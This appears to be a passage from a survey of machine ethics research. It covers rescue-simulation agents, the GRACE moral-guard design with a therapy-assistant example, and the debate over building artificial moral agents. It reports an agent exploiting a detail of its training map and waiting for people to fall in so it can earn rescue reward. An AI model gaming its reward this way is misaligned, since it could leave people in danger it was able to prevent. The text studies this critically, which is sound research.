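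Dargasz objects that the weighted agent was exploiting a detail of the training map, how long a person stays afloat, which the judge was assumed not to know. That is a fair doubt about how well the behaviour would carry over beyond that map. But the conflict between the two rules is partly a result of how the design defines the duty. Only the rescue network's preferred next move counts as complying, so waiting one step is a breach. If the duty were to reach the person in time, waiting could satisfy both rules.

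Strangely, the weighted agent also went to the spot where someone was about to fall in, waited for the fall and then rescued them. The simulation gave it no way to warn anyone, so waiting there was useful. But rewarding each rescue would give an agent that could prevent the fall a reason not to. The duty to rescue creates no such incentive because it applies only once someone is in the water, though it doesn't require the agent to prevent falls either.

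When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot, both agents failed most of the time. The reason-based agent still had the right rule, but its rescue network kept directing it to the old spot. Retraining that one network solved the problem, whereas the other agent needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining. In another test, a person who had always blocked one bridge now blocked the other, and the reason-based agent pushed that person in 438 of 1,000 trips. It had the rule against pushing, but the network that estimates danger had learned the person's old position. On a larger map with three bridges, calculating an ethical weight took more than two hours without finishing, while the reason-based agent still performed well.

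Its rules also ignore probabilities. Dargasz started the agent 1,000 times in a state where its duties conflicted, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person on the bridge into the water. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed someone into the water on 456 trips and arrived in time on 761. When she raised that chance to 30%, it pushed someone in on 450 trips but arrived in time on only 413. She concedes that such figures might justify a different priority, and that the agent has no straightforward way to account for them.

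The shield has a related problem, since it blocks an action only if the estimated risk of pushing someone is above 0.8. It worked here because the network had learned from a version in which every collision pushed the person in. If the network had learned the true risk of 50%, the shield would have let the agent walk into people.

The judge in these tests was also a program with fixed rules, so nobody yet knows how well the agent would learn from people. The simulation supplied the morally relevant facts as labels, so the agent did not have to recognise them itself.

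### A therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues extend the approach to agents of almost any kind, including language models. Their design, GRACE, has a moral module that determines which kinds of action are permissible, a decision-making module that pursues the task within those limits, and a guard that blocks any other action. They present a worked example but have not yet evaluated the full system.

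In the example, a therapy assistant has a rule to protect private data. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The rule covers his location, so the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the foreseeable harm, so the module adds a rule to report such harm and ranks it above the privacy rule.

The patient then writes again and asks the assistant not to intervene. Another rule requires it to follow patients' wishes, and there is no ranking between that rule and the duty to report. GRACE passes both options to the decision-making module, which may base its choice on the risk to the patient but also on its own task. Although the design separates morality from the task, the task can then help settle a moral conflict. A cautious designer would have the system refer such cases to a person.

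Jahn and colleagues treat the system as if it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one. This approach answers the objection about a single number, and the guard answers the objection about prices for the violations it recognises. Neither addresses whether complying for reward has moral worth.

### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject the premise that machines should reason morally. They examine six reasons machine ethicists give for building such machines: they are inevitable, they would prevent harm, the public needs to trust them, they would prevent immoral use, they would reason better than people, and building them would teach us about morality. They find none sufficient. If the aim is to prevent harm, for example, a designer can make the machine safe without calling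 it moral. They put the burden of proof on machine ethicists and argue that commercial development should stop until someone meets it.

Poulsen and colleagues, a group of machine ethicists and commentators, replied the same year in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They considered each of the six reasons and did not all share them, but they agreed that the scientific study of such agents is valuable, which is compatible with a halt to commercial products. Formosa and Ryan (2021), in *Making Moral Machines*, go further and argue that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They also want to replace the general dispute with narrower ones about which agents suit which settings and purposes.

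The point about safety is convincing for the hospital corridor, where a sensor that stops the robot near people would prevent most of the harm. It is less convincing for the therapy assistant, because keeping silent protects the patient's privacy but reporting may save his life. The goal of making the assistant safe does not settle which it should do.

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn offer a different argument against machines with a moral character. When people trust someone's moral judgement, they also let that person make exceptions and answer for them afterwards. People allow one another this discretion partly because nothing better is available, and partly because persons have a claim to it. A machine has no such claim by default, and it would use the discretion mostly where nobody is checking. They conclude that a machine should be unable to violate clear prohibitions, in which case its motives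 don't matter.

Under this argument, moral reasoning stays in the system but moves into explicit rules that people can inspect and dispute. GRACE, which Baum and Jahn helped design, works this way. Baum and Jahn accept that some norms, such as those against manipulation or misleading emphasis, need case-by-case interpretation, and that something like a moral disposition may be unavoidable there. *Decision-makers without reasons* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from Utrecht University, questions whether AI systems can do this kind of interpretation. It argues that they lack the skill of seeing which features of a situation matter morally, though systems that function morally may be feasible in limited domains. A hospital corridor could be such a domain, but a therapy session is much harder because the assistant has to judge what a patient really wants and how serious a threat is.
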